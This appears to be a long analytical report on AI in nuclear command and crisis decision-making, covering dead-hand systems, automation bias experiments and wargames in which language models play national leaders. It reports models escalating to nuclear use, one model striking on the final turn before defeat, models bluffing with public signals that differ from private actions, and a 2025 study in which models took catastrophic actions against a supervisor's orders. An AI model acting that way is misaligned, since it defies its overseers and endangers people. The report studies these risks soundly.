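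Each of these steps makes errors more dangerous. Forces on high alert can carry out a mistaken order before anyone catches the mistake, and an opponent may think those forces are preparing to attack. Under launch on warning, a false alarm can lead to a launch that nobody can recall. Pre-delegation increases the number of people whose misjudgement could start a nuclear war. If ten commanders each had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the capital had been destroyed, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10 percent.

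Pre-delegation also has a stabilising effect, because an enemy gains less by killing the leader. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an early version of a study of automated nuclear threats, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

This argument is a deduction, and several of its steps can fail. A government whose submarines an enemy cannot find has little reason to think that a quick conventional defeat would end its ability to retaliate. Horowitz himself notes that leaders usually want to keep control over escalation and that armed forces distrust systems they cannot fully test. Rapid strikes may also fail to cause a rapid collapse, as in Iran. The argument is therefore most convincing for a state with a small, exposed arsenal and a much stronger opponent.

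Hypersonic weapons also shorten the time to respond. Horowitz thinks AI differs from them because people are also tempted to trust the machine's judgement, and are more likely to do so when they are short of time.

### Automated systems that react to each other

The danger grows if both sides automate, because each side's response becomes data for the other side's system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compare this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading erased about a trillion dollars in stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that AI could lead to similar "flash wars".

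A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of each system's rules for responding. Suppose each side's system answers every move with one k times as strong. After n moves, the response is kⁿ times as strong as the first move. If k is 0.8, the exchange fades to about 1 percent of its original strength after 20 moves. If k is 1.2, it grows 38-fold. In this model, speed affects only how long people have to intervene. Twenty moves take nearly three weeks at one a day and 20 minutes at one a minute. Fast systems with cautious rules could therefore be safer than slow systems with aggressive ones, though neither side can be sure of the other's rules.

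Johnson (2025) describes a fictional "2030 Flash War" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. China's AI command system classifies the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommends sending drones and mobilising missile defences. Taiwan's system classifies these moves as aggression and automatically deploys coastal missile batteries. The two systems keep misclassifying routine manoeuvres, their operators cannot keep up with the recommendations, and the crisis ends in a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours.

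The early steps are plausible, because each system detects real military movements and misidentifies only their purpose. The last step is less plausible, because Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and Johnson does not explain who orders a nuclear strike or why. Forty-eight hours would also give leaders time to call each other, so the scenario depends on leaders not using that time. The scenario can help identify ways a crisis could go wrong, but it is not evidence of how likely they are.

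RAND tested the idea in a war game about a future conventional confrontation in East Asia, in which armed forces relied heavily on AI and autonomous systems (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*). Players could choose how autonomous their systems were, and some used that choice to signal resolve. According to the findings that DefenceTalk republished, the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. In the model above, a system that misses such signals keeps k above 1 when a person might have lowered it.

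The game is now mainly of historical interest because it tested an imagined version of AI before modern language models existed. A single exploratory game cannot establish a rate of escalation, and Wong and colleagues called for more games with other scenarios. The game also dealt with conventional forces, so it is stronger evidence that fast machines can widen a conventional war than that they would cause a nuclear one.

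In newer wargames, language models play the leaders. One team, writing in War on the Rocks, suggests that escalation may depend more on the goals set in a game than on which model plays it. The team ran each of its three cases only a few times and says it cannot settle the question. Such games test what a model would choose, which is a separate problem from how little time people would have to stop it.

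### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system because it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could retaliate. If the system's radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to a crew in a bunker.

The Soviet Perimeter system could have made a crisis calmer. A Soviet leader who expected a strike on Moscow to prevent any retaliation had a reason to fire at the first warning. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait to see whether the missiles were real, because retaliation no longer depended on anyone in Moscow surviving. A false satellite alarm would not have set off the system, which needed actual explosions. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders without deterring American ones.

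Accounts differ on how much the system left for a person to decide. In one version, the official in the bunker decided whether to launch. In another, which Horowitz says most accounts support, the system would first contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets carrying the order to attack. He adds that experts also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

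How dangerous a malfunction would have been depends on which side of this dispute is right. If an official had to decide whether to fire the rockets, one who doubted the evidence could have refused to act, much as Petrov did in 1983. If the rockets fired automatically, the attack order would already have gone out, and only the missile crews could have stopped the attack, by disobeying.

*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an American counterpart to the Soviet rockets, a missile that would have broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to send orders. Automating the delivery of an order is much less risky than automating the decision to send one.

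Perimeter's two conditions could also have been met by accident if a single nuclear explosion, for instance from a weapons accident or a limited strike, had coincided with a communications failure. Conventional attacks on shared networks make such a failure more likely, and AI that selects heavily used communication links as targets would increase the risk further.

### The case for an American dead hand

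In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States should have its own automated system for nuclear retaliation. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater drones leave so little time that a first strike could cripple American nuclear command before a president could respond. The system would retaliate anyway, and an enemy who knew this would have less reason to strike.

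Cortino and Murphy explain that American nuclear command works under an "always/never" rule. The weapons must always be ready to fire when the president orders it, and must never fire by accident or without that order. Lowther and McGiffin worry about the "always" requirement, while their critics reply that an automated launch puts the "never" requirement at risk.

Submarines already address much of the first concern. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues saw no credible threat to American missile submarines on patrol, and Sanchez's more recent work suggests that AI has not created one. The remaining weakness is communication, because a launch order has to reach the submarines after an attack. More radio links and protected command posts can reduce that weakness while leaving the decision to a person.

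The argument that new weapons justify the system depends on what triggers it. If the system acts on warning, it cannot respond to a stealthy cruise missile that no sensor detects, which is one of the threats meant to justify it. A system triggered by nuclear explosions, as Perimeter was, can respond to such an attack, but it doesn't need to make split-second decisions and has little need for AI.

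Another risk is error, which Schwartz and Horowitz say could come from software faults, hacking, automation bias and the lack of data on real nuclear wars. They cite the automated flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019 even though the industry had far more experience with flying than anyone has with nuclear war.

A dead hand could still reduce the overall risk if it removed more danger than it added. Suppose, with invented figures, that a president under pressure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching on a false alarm during a crisis, and that a dead hand cuts this to 1 in 10,000 by allowing the president to wait. The system then reduces the overall risk only if its own chance of firing by mistake is below 9 in 10,000 per crisis. To show this with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 3,300 realistic trials without a failure. They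 could run that many simulations, but they could not know whether they resembled a real crisis. For a state that already has secure submarines, the benefit is smaller, so the system would have to be even more reliable to be worth having.

### Automated threats: the survey experiment

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to win a dispute rather than deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that Perimeter was defensive and ask what would happen if an invader used such a system to keep others out of a war. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin both sides. A computer takes no account of that ruin unless someone has programmed it to, so handing it the decision can make the threat more believable. This resembles a game of chicken, in which two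 drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, where one driver throws out the steering wheel to show that he cannot swerve.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Respondents then estimated the chance of Russian nuclear use and said whether they would support defying the threat.

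| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each read one version | Each read one version, with milder wording | Each read both versions, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | up 12 percentage points | up | none (about 39 percent either way) |
| Effect on willingness to defy the threat | down | down, but not statistically significant | down about 9 percentage points |
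| Effect on the perceived risk of accidental use | up 13 percentage points | up | no significant effect |

In the first survey, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. Even so, 42 to 47 percent supported defying Putin, depending on the version they read. The first survey's statement that a computer would make the final decision may have exaggerated the contrast, and the second survey dropped it.

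Automation made the MPs more willing to back down but, puzzlingly, did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. The nine-point effect amounts to only ten or eleven MPs, and respondents who saw both versions could have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

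In the first survey, automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The second survey found no significant effect on willingness to back down, and the MPs did not find the automated threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz reported both effects when they presented the results to a wider audience in August 2026, but only the first survey supports both. The results are better evidence that a leader might be tempted to try automation than that it would work.

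Threats can also backfire. In the earlier version of the study, the public saw Russia as more threatening after an automated threat than after a vague one that did not mention nuclear weapons. They were also more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. These differences did not appear between the automated threat and an explicit nuclear threat under human control, so most of the reaction seems to come from the nuclear threat itself.

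A survey can isolate the effect of one sentence in a scenario, which no historical case can do, but it cannot reproduce a cabinet meeting with classified intelligence, allied governments on the telephone and lives at stake. The scenario also told respondents that the system was on. A real government would have to decide whether Putin had given up control or was only pretending, and any leader making such a threat would face that doubt.

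## Machine advice and human judgement

A computer can influence a nuclear decision even if it has no authority to launch weapons. Staff choose what information and options a leader sees, and they increasingly use software to prepare both. The 2022 American nuclear policy review, which Horowitz quotes, commits the United States to keeping a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions. But that person may simply pass on what the software produced.

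### Describing, predicting and recommending

Some decision-support systems only describe a situation, such as by merging reports into a map or summarising the night's intelligence. They bias decisions mainly by leaving information out. Suppose several reports say that an enemy missile brigade has left its garrison, and one adds that the brigade does this every October. A summary without that detail contains no false statement, but it raises q, the leader's belief that a nuclear attack is coming.

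Predictive systems assign probabilities to what may happen next. In the earlier example of a single nuclear strike meant to force a ceasefire, a leader facing a humiliating withdrawal needed a two-in-three chance of success, so a forecast of 70 percent would favour the strike and one of 60 percent would not. Nobody could say which forecast was more accurate, because no state has ever tried such a strike against a nuclear-armed opponent.

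A system that recommends actions also influences which options people consider. If it offers a large strike, a medium strike and no response, the medium strike looks moderate, but it would look less so if the list included a ceasefire offer and a private message to the other capital. Recommendations also affect accountability, because an officer can blame the software for a mistake made by following its advice but not for one made by overruling it.

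*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that most military systems of this kind are still in development, though armed forces already use some in combat. Language models blur the differences between the three kinds because one reply can summarise the reports, forecast the enemy's reaction and propose a plan in the same confident prose. A reader may not notice which parts are facts and which are guesses.

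### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguish what machines do well from what they leave to people. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means interpreting the data, and judgement means working out how best to act in line with one's goals and values.

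Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. War often lacks both. They therefore expect armed forces that rely on AI to face uncertainty, friction and controversy, and to depend more on people than before.

In the first-use condition, the probability q is a prediction, which better sensors and software can improve. The loss from waiting, C, is partly a judgement. A model might estimate how much territory a state would lose by waiting, but it cannot measure how much that territory matters compared with the risk of losing cities.

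This distinction describes what software can produce less accurately in 2026, because current models readily recommend actions and give reasons that include values. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave models a purely strategic problem that did not mention ethics or civilians, and some declined to launch, citing the "moral cost".

The distinction still matters when deciding who should supply the values. If a staff officer asks for a recommendation without stating what the government cares about, the model will still give one. Its priorities then come from its training and accidents of wording, and no elected leader has chosen them. This supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion that people are important, but for a different reason. They feared that judgement would be missing, whereas a model may now supply it without anyone noticing.

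### Experiments on automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a widely cited test of automation bias in 1999. People who monitored a system unaided did better than people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Horowitz quotes the researchers' explanation that participants with the aid missed events because it had not pointed them out (errors of omission) and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

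Both errors could occur in a warning centre. An officer who trusts the screen may not check the raw data when the screen shows no attack, and may report an attack when it shows a false one. Petrov avoided the second error in 1983.

Making the aid more accurate does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a tool errs in 10 of 100 cases and its wary users catch eight of the errors, so two get through. A better tool errs in only two of 100 cases, but its users trust it more and catch one error in five, so an average of 1.6 get through. The number of errors that get through falls by only 20 percent, although the tool makes 80 percent fewer.

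During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people, including the crew of a British Tornado. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a chain of failures by machines and people. The system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe made errors, and the units' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. The accidents are therefore evidence about how an organisation used a machine as well as about the psychology of individual operators.

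Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft with some or all of the distinguishing features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

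People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted them in about half the rounds. If they changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they followed it in nearly half of all disagreements.

Reliance on the algorithm varied with people's background in AI. The table shows the estimated chance that a respondent would switch after advice from the algorithm.

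| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At its peak, in between | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it more than those who knew less or more. They compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. Many senior officials may belong to this middle group, since they have used AI tools but have never studied how those tools fail.

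The differences are modest, however, and few respondents were at the upper end of the scale, with only 25 of 9,016 getting both knowledge questions completely right. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it is sensible to accept good advice. Stronger evidence for education comes from respondents who had done badly in practice. Their accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

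Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better calibrated trust in the algorithm. Military training may explain the difference, but so may the cadets' two extra years of exposure to chatbots, since the public had answered by mid-2023. The cadets had also volunteered, in return for a tiny amount of course credit.

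Neither experiment resembles a nuclear crisis. Respondents identified single aircraft, a wrong answer harmed nobody, and no superior was waiting for a reply. The results show that trust in a machine varies with knowledge and can probably improve with training, but not how often a warning officer would accept a false report of attack.

### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

In Horowitz's account of how people adopt a technology, they first go through a hype period, when they trust the machine too much. Disappointments and accidents then lead to a trust gap, when they trust it too little. With more experience, they reach a third stage, calibration, where their expectations match what the machine can do.

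He considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because an armed force might rely on an untested warning algorithm, or overrate its own surveillance and so take risks in a crisis. Trusting a system too little can also cause deaths, and Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

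In nuclear warning, undertrust would be most dangerous when the machine is right that no attack is coming. In the earlier example, a second sensor that detected nothing cut the estimated probability of attack from 91 to 9 percent. A leader who dismissed that sensor as unproven would still put the probability at 91 percent. The safest level of trust therefore depends on what the machine reports as well as on its overall accuracy. Horowitz suggests that a little undertrust might be a useful hedge when an algorithm reports an attack, but the same doubt would do harm when the algorithm reports that an alarm is false.

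His historical examples show that undertrust can last. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, which probably hurt the army's performance. In more recent surveys, ground troops wanted air support from crewed aircraft even when a drone had identical capabilities.

The third stage may be hard to reach in nuclear affairs. People learn how far to trust a tool by comparing its output with what happens. Warning officers can do this for false alarms, which are fairly common, but they have never seen a real nuclear attack. Advice on escalation is even harder to check, since nobody learns what would have happened if the leader had chosen differently. The tools also change quickly, as Maven's switch to a different language model in 2026 showed.

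The aircraft experiments support Horowitz's recommendation of training and education. He also says his model is only notional, and that some technologies improve so steadily that users never go through a period of hype. The three stages are more useful for diagnosing one unit's attitude to one tool than for predicting when armed forces as a whole will use AI safely.

### Early simulations with language models

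Researchers have tried to learn what language models would advise by having them play national leaders. The best-known early test is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, one model played eight fictional countries over 14 days and chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three starting situations.

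All five models escalated at first, and most occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons. The worst was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model produce answers people prefer. One reason it generated for a full nuclear attack was "I just want to have peace in the world." Armed forces would be unlikely to use such an unfinished model as an adviser, and all five models are now obsolete.

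Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices changed with the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show how often either group would use nuclear weapons, but it is valuable because few studies have compared models with people.

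Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that simple instructions could prevent much of the escalation. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. In the unmodified game, the model took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per country per run, or about six across all ten runs. With the de-escalation instruction, it took none.

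This is good evidence that the aggressiveness of at least one small model is adjustable. But a user who can reduce it with 50 words can presumably also increase it. The score also did not measure whether each country achieved its aims, so a model that conceded everything would have scored very well.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, including some designed to reason at length before answering. The models also took catastrophic actions in simulations, in some cases against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not prevent this.

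### GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini as national leaders

Payne (2026) ran the most detailed of these simulations in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

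On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The program showed the models only a verbal description of each action and hid its numerical value, which was between −95 and 1,000. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

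In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or exceeded 450, the value of a limited nuclear strike. The table counts a model playing itself as two sides.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides played | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Reached 450 (limited nuclear use) or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Reached 850 (nuclear threat against cities) or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Reached 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) | 0 | 1, by choice | 2, both by accident |
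| Wins against other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in only one of six attempts and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached 450 all eight times. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on the last turn before defeat, describing them as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into all-out war. Payne suggests that training had given the model a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute ban, though he notes that outsiders cannot prove this.

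Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 actions at nuclear levels. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

The game's design explains part of this aggressiveness. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, so conceding meant losing ground. A large enough lead ended the game. An all-out nuclear strike could win outright unless the opponent launched one on the same turn. In the first-use condition, the game's rules made A, the loss from going first, far too low, because the victim of a winning strike could not retaliate.

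The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, both sides were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy was ready. In another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the leaders. Both games had deadlines, so Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

The headline figure also overstates nuclear use. The scale ranked threatening to destroy cities (850) above actual tactical strikes (450 to 725), so a model that went straight to the threat would count as having passed the level of nuclear use without firing anything. Accidents, which occurred in 86 percent of games, could also push a model past a threshold.

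Even so, comparing the models is informative, because the three behaved differently under the same rules. The absolute rates are a much weaker guide to what these models would advise in a real crisis.

### The same model in other tests

Two studies from August 2026 can be used to check Payne's results, since both include GPT-5.2. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

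Touchent's test was much harsher. Nine models advised a fictional country that had already armed its nuclear weapons, in a conflict with an enemy that had none and could not retaliate. According to the prompt, the leadership expected to win. Touchent varied whether the country was losing, level or far ahead, wrote the prompt in four languages and ran each combination 30 times.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
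|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long game that rewarded escalation | Reached 450 or higher in 1 of 6 attempts |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same rules, with defeat approaching | Reached 450 or higher in 8 of 8 attempts |
| Touchent | One move, with no possible retaliation | 93 to 100% of runs |

One model therefore appears almost pacifist in one test and almost certain to launch in another. Part of the gap arises because a rate per game is higher than a rate per answer. A 2 percent chance of nuclear use per decision becomes 33 percent over 20 independent decisions. The rest probably comes from the stakes and the instructions. Touchent's game removed the danger of retaliation, and with it the main practical reason for restraint.

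Small changes in wording also mattered. In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when it was already far ahead and the prompt was in English, but never when the prompt was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93 percent; with an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 percent. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

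Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects from wording. Sentences that warned of a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The change was not significant for the other five models. The choice of country had a stronger effect. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States.

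The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

### What a simulated leader reveals about a real adviser

A simulation shows what a model chooses when nobody can overrule it. When a model advises a leader, its influence also depends on what the leader asks, how far the leader trusts the answer and who else is present. The aircraft experiments tested how people used simple advice, while the crisis simulations tested models alone. Jensen and colleagues call for studies that combine the two. They also want experts to answer their scenarios, because without those answers nobody can say whether 10 percent is a high rate of nuclear threats.

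If a model used as an adviser gives a different answer when asked again, two staff officers could bring a leader opposite recommendations from the same software that look equally well argued. A leader who saw only one would not know the other existed.

The country effect could mislead intelligence analysts. If they use a model to forecast North Korea's next move, it may predict nuclear threats three times as often as it would for the United States in the same situation. That difference could reflect real policy or a stereotype in the training data, and the benchmark cannot separate the two. If it is a stereotype, the forecast would raise American leaders' q without any new evidence about North Korea.

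Every model in the benchmark avoided nuclear use in at least 98 percent of answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Such threats might frighten the other side, so the simulations are better evidence that machine advice could worsen a crisis in its early stages than that it would persuade a leader to start a nuclear war.

### Using AI to question a decision

The same abilities could make advice safer if staff used them to challenge plans instead of writing them. A model could list the assumptions behind a plan, suggest missing options or argue the opponent's case, even when junior officers are afraid to contradict their superiors.

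There is some evidence that models will advise against a plan that a decision-maker favours. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) describes a business experiment in which a model advised a vice-president on investments. When an earlier investment had gone badly and the vice-president wanted to put in more money, the model supported this in none of 500 cases. This is encouraging for situations in which a leader is tempted to gamble on escalation because a war is going badly.

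The other results suggest that the model was contradicting the vice-president as well as weighing how the investment had performed, and leaders soon learn to ignore an adviser who always disagrees. After good results, the model supported the vice-president's wish to invest more in only 28 of 500 cases. But when the vice-president wanted to move the money elsewhere, the model favoured sticking with the successful investment in 429 of 500.

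The evidence that models widen the range of options is also mixed. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 on other nuclear topics. The models then proposed steps such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one of the 40 proposals had a nuclear element. But most of the proposals combined or qualified options already on the list, so they were more refinements than new ideas. A refinement can still be valuable in a real crisis, for instance if it pairs a demand with a way out.

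To argue the opponent's view, a model must predict how the opponent thinks. Payne's models did this fairly well in ordinary turns. Their forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's move 51 to 66 percent of the time. They failed badly when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour. On the last turn before GPT-5.2's nuclear strikes, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had backed away from its threats so often. A human analyst might have made the same mistake, but a leader should not expect a model to foresee a sudden change just because it has explained past behaviour well.

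Staff could make use of the inconsistency in models' answers by putting the same question to several models, several times and in more than one language, and showing the leader the spread of answers. In the benchmark, 11 percent of escalation questions produced both "no escalation" and a nuclear option from the same model. A leader who saw that split would know not to rely on either answer. This check takes little effort, but it works only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on similar text may make the same ones.

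Rehearsing crises in peacetime is probably the safest use, because nobody has to act on the output and experts have time to examine it. Payne points out that models can play thousands of games, far more than human players could, and can test many versions of a crisis. Staff could then study the few games that went wrong and replay them with people. As with Ellsberg's framework, this would help planners find questions they had missed. None of these studies shows that such rehearsals improve leaders' decisions, and Payne says that researchers must first check the models against known patterns of human behaviour.

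The missing concessions show why that check matters. In the war games about Taiwan, diplomacy did far more than nuclear threats to stop the China teams from gambling. A simulation in which nobody makes concessions would leave out the kind of offer that worked. Leaders who trained on it might enter a real crisis believing that their opponents never back down.

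## How the effect differs between nuclear rivals

The same AI tool can be harmless in one nuclear rivalry and dangerous in another, and Horowitz attributes this to how secure each state feels. The more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. A state that fears being disarmed has more reason to take that risk.

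### Horowitz's second-strike thesis

Horowitz assumes that risky uses of AI have benefits. An uncrewed bomber that refuels in the air could stay up for weeks, and an uncrewed submarine could stay at sea for years, so an enemy would have fewer chances to catch either at its base. Automated warning would be faster than human warning. But these systems would be less reliable, because nobody on board could question a mistaken order and the software has never been used in a real nuclear attack. He also assumes that leaders want to control nuclear use and that armed forces want weapons that work, so they would normally reject such systems unless they feared for their arsenal.

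A simple inequality shows how this choice might work. Let s be a leader's estimate of the chance that enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Let G be the benefit of automation if they would not survive, e the chance that the automated system causes a disaster, and L the loss from that disaster. Automation looks worthwhile when:

(1 − s)G > eL

Suppose, with invented figures, that G is 10, e is 1 percent and L is 100. The tipping point is then s = 90 percent. A leader who puts survival at 95 percent would expect to gain 0.5 from automation and lose 1, and so would reject it. A leader who puts survival at 80 percent would expect to gain 2 and lose 1, and so would accept it. If engineers cut e to 0.2 percent, the expected loss would fall to 0.2 and even the first leader would accept automation. A leader's confidence in survival therefore matters most while the technology is unreliable.

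The United States fits the thesis because it has secure submarines and its officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016, General Robin Rand, who led the Air Force's nuclear forces, said that the planned B-21 bomber would have a crew because he liked "the man in the loop".

Russia is harder to explain because it has the world's largest usable arsenal yet has shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, that Russia claimed to have tested its Poseidon torpedo in October 2025 and the next month launched a submarine designed to carry it. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it sees its conventional forces as inferior. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) add in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russian leaders have long believed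 American missile defences could one day undermine their ability to retaliate. That belief would fit the thesis, since Russia would then be less confident in its ability to retaliate than the size of its arsenal implies. But analysts cannot test the thesis if they infer a state's confidence from the weapons it builds.

The type of government may matter as much. Horowitz notes that autocrats often distrust their officers and may see automation as a way to ensure their orders are carried out. Comparing the United States, which is both secure and democratic, with North Korea, which is neither, cannot separate the two explanations. Britain, France, India and Israel would be better tests because they are democracies with much smaller arsenals. But nuclear secrecy is tight everywhere, and Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command is so far used mainly for supporting work, such as predicting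 when equipment will need repair. The thesis is therefore a reasonable prediction, but there is very little evidence for or against it.

### Conventional AI and a rival's confidence

Confidence in its second-strike capability does not seem to restrain a state from using AI in conventional war. The United States is probably the most confident nuclear power, and it used Maven extensively in its war on Iran. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, points out that official US policy promises "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of conventional weapons. She warns that this difference could cause problems for weapons that have both nuclear and conventional roles. Horowitz accepts that conventional AI could strain stability even if every state were as careful as possible with AI in its nuclear forces.

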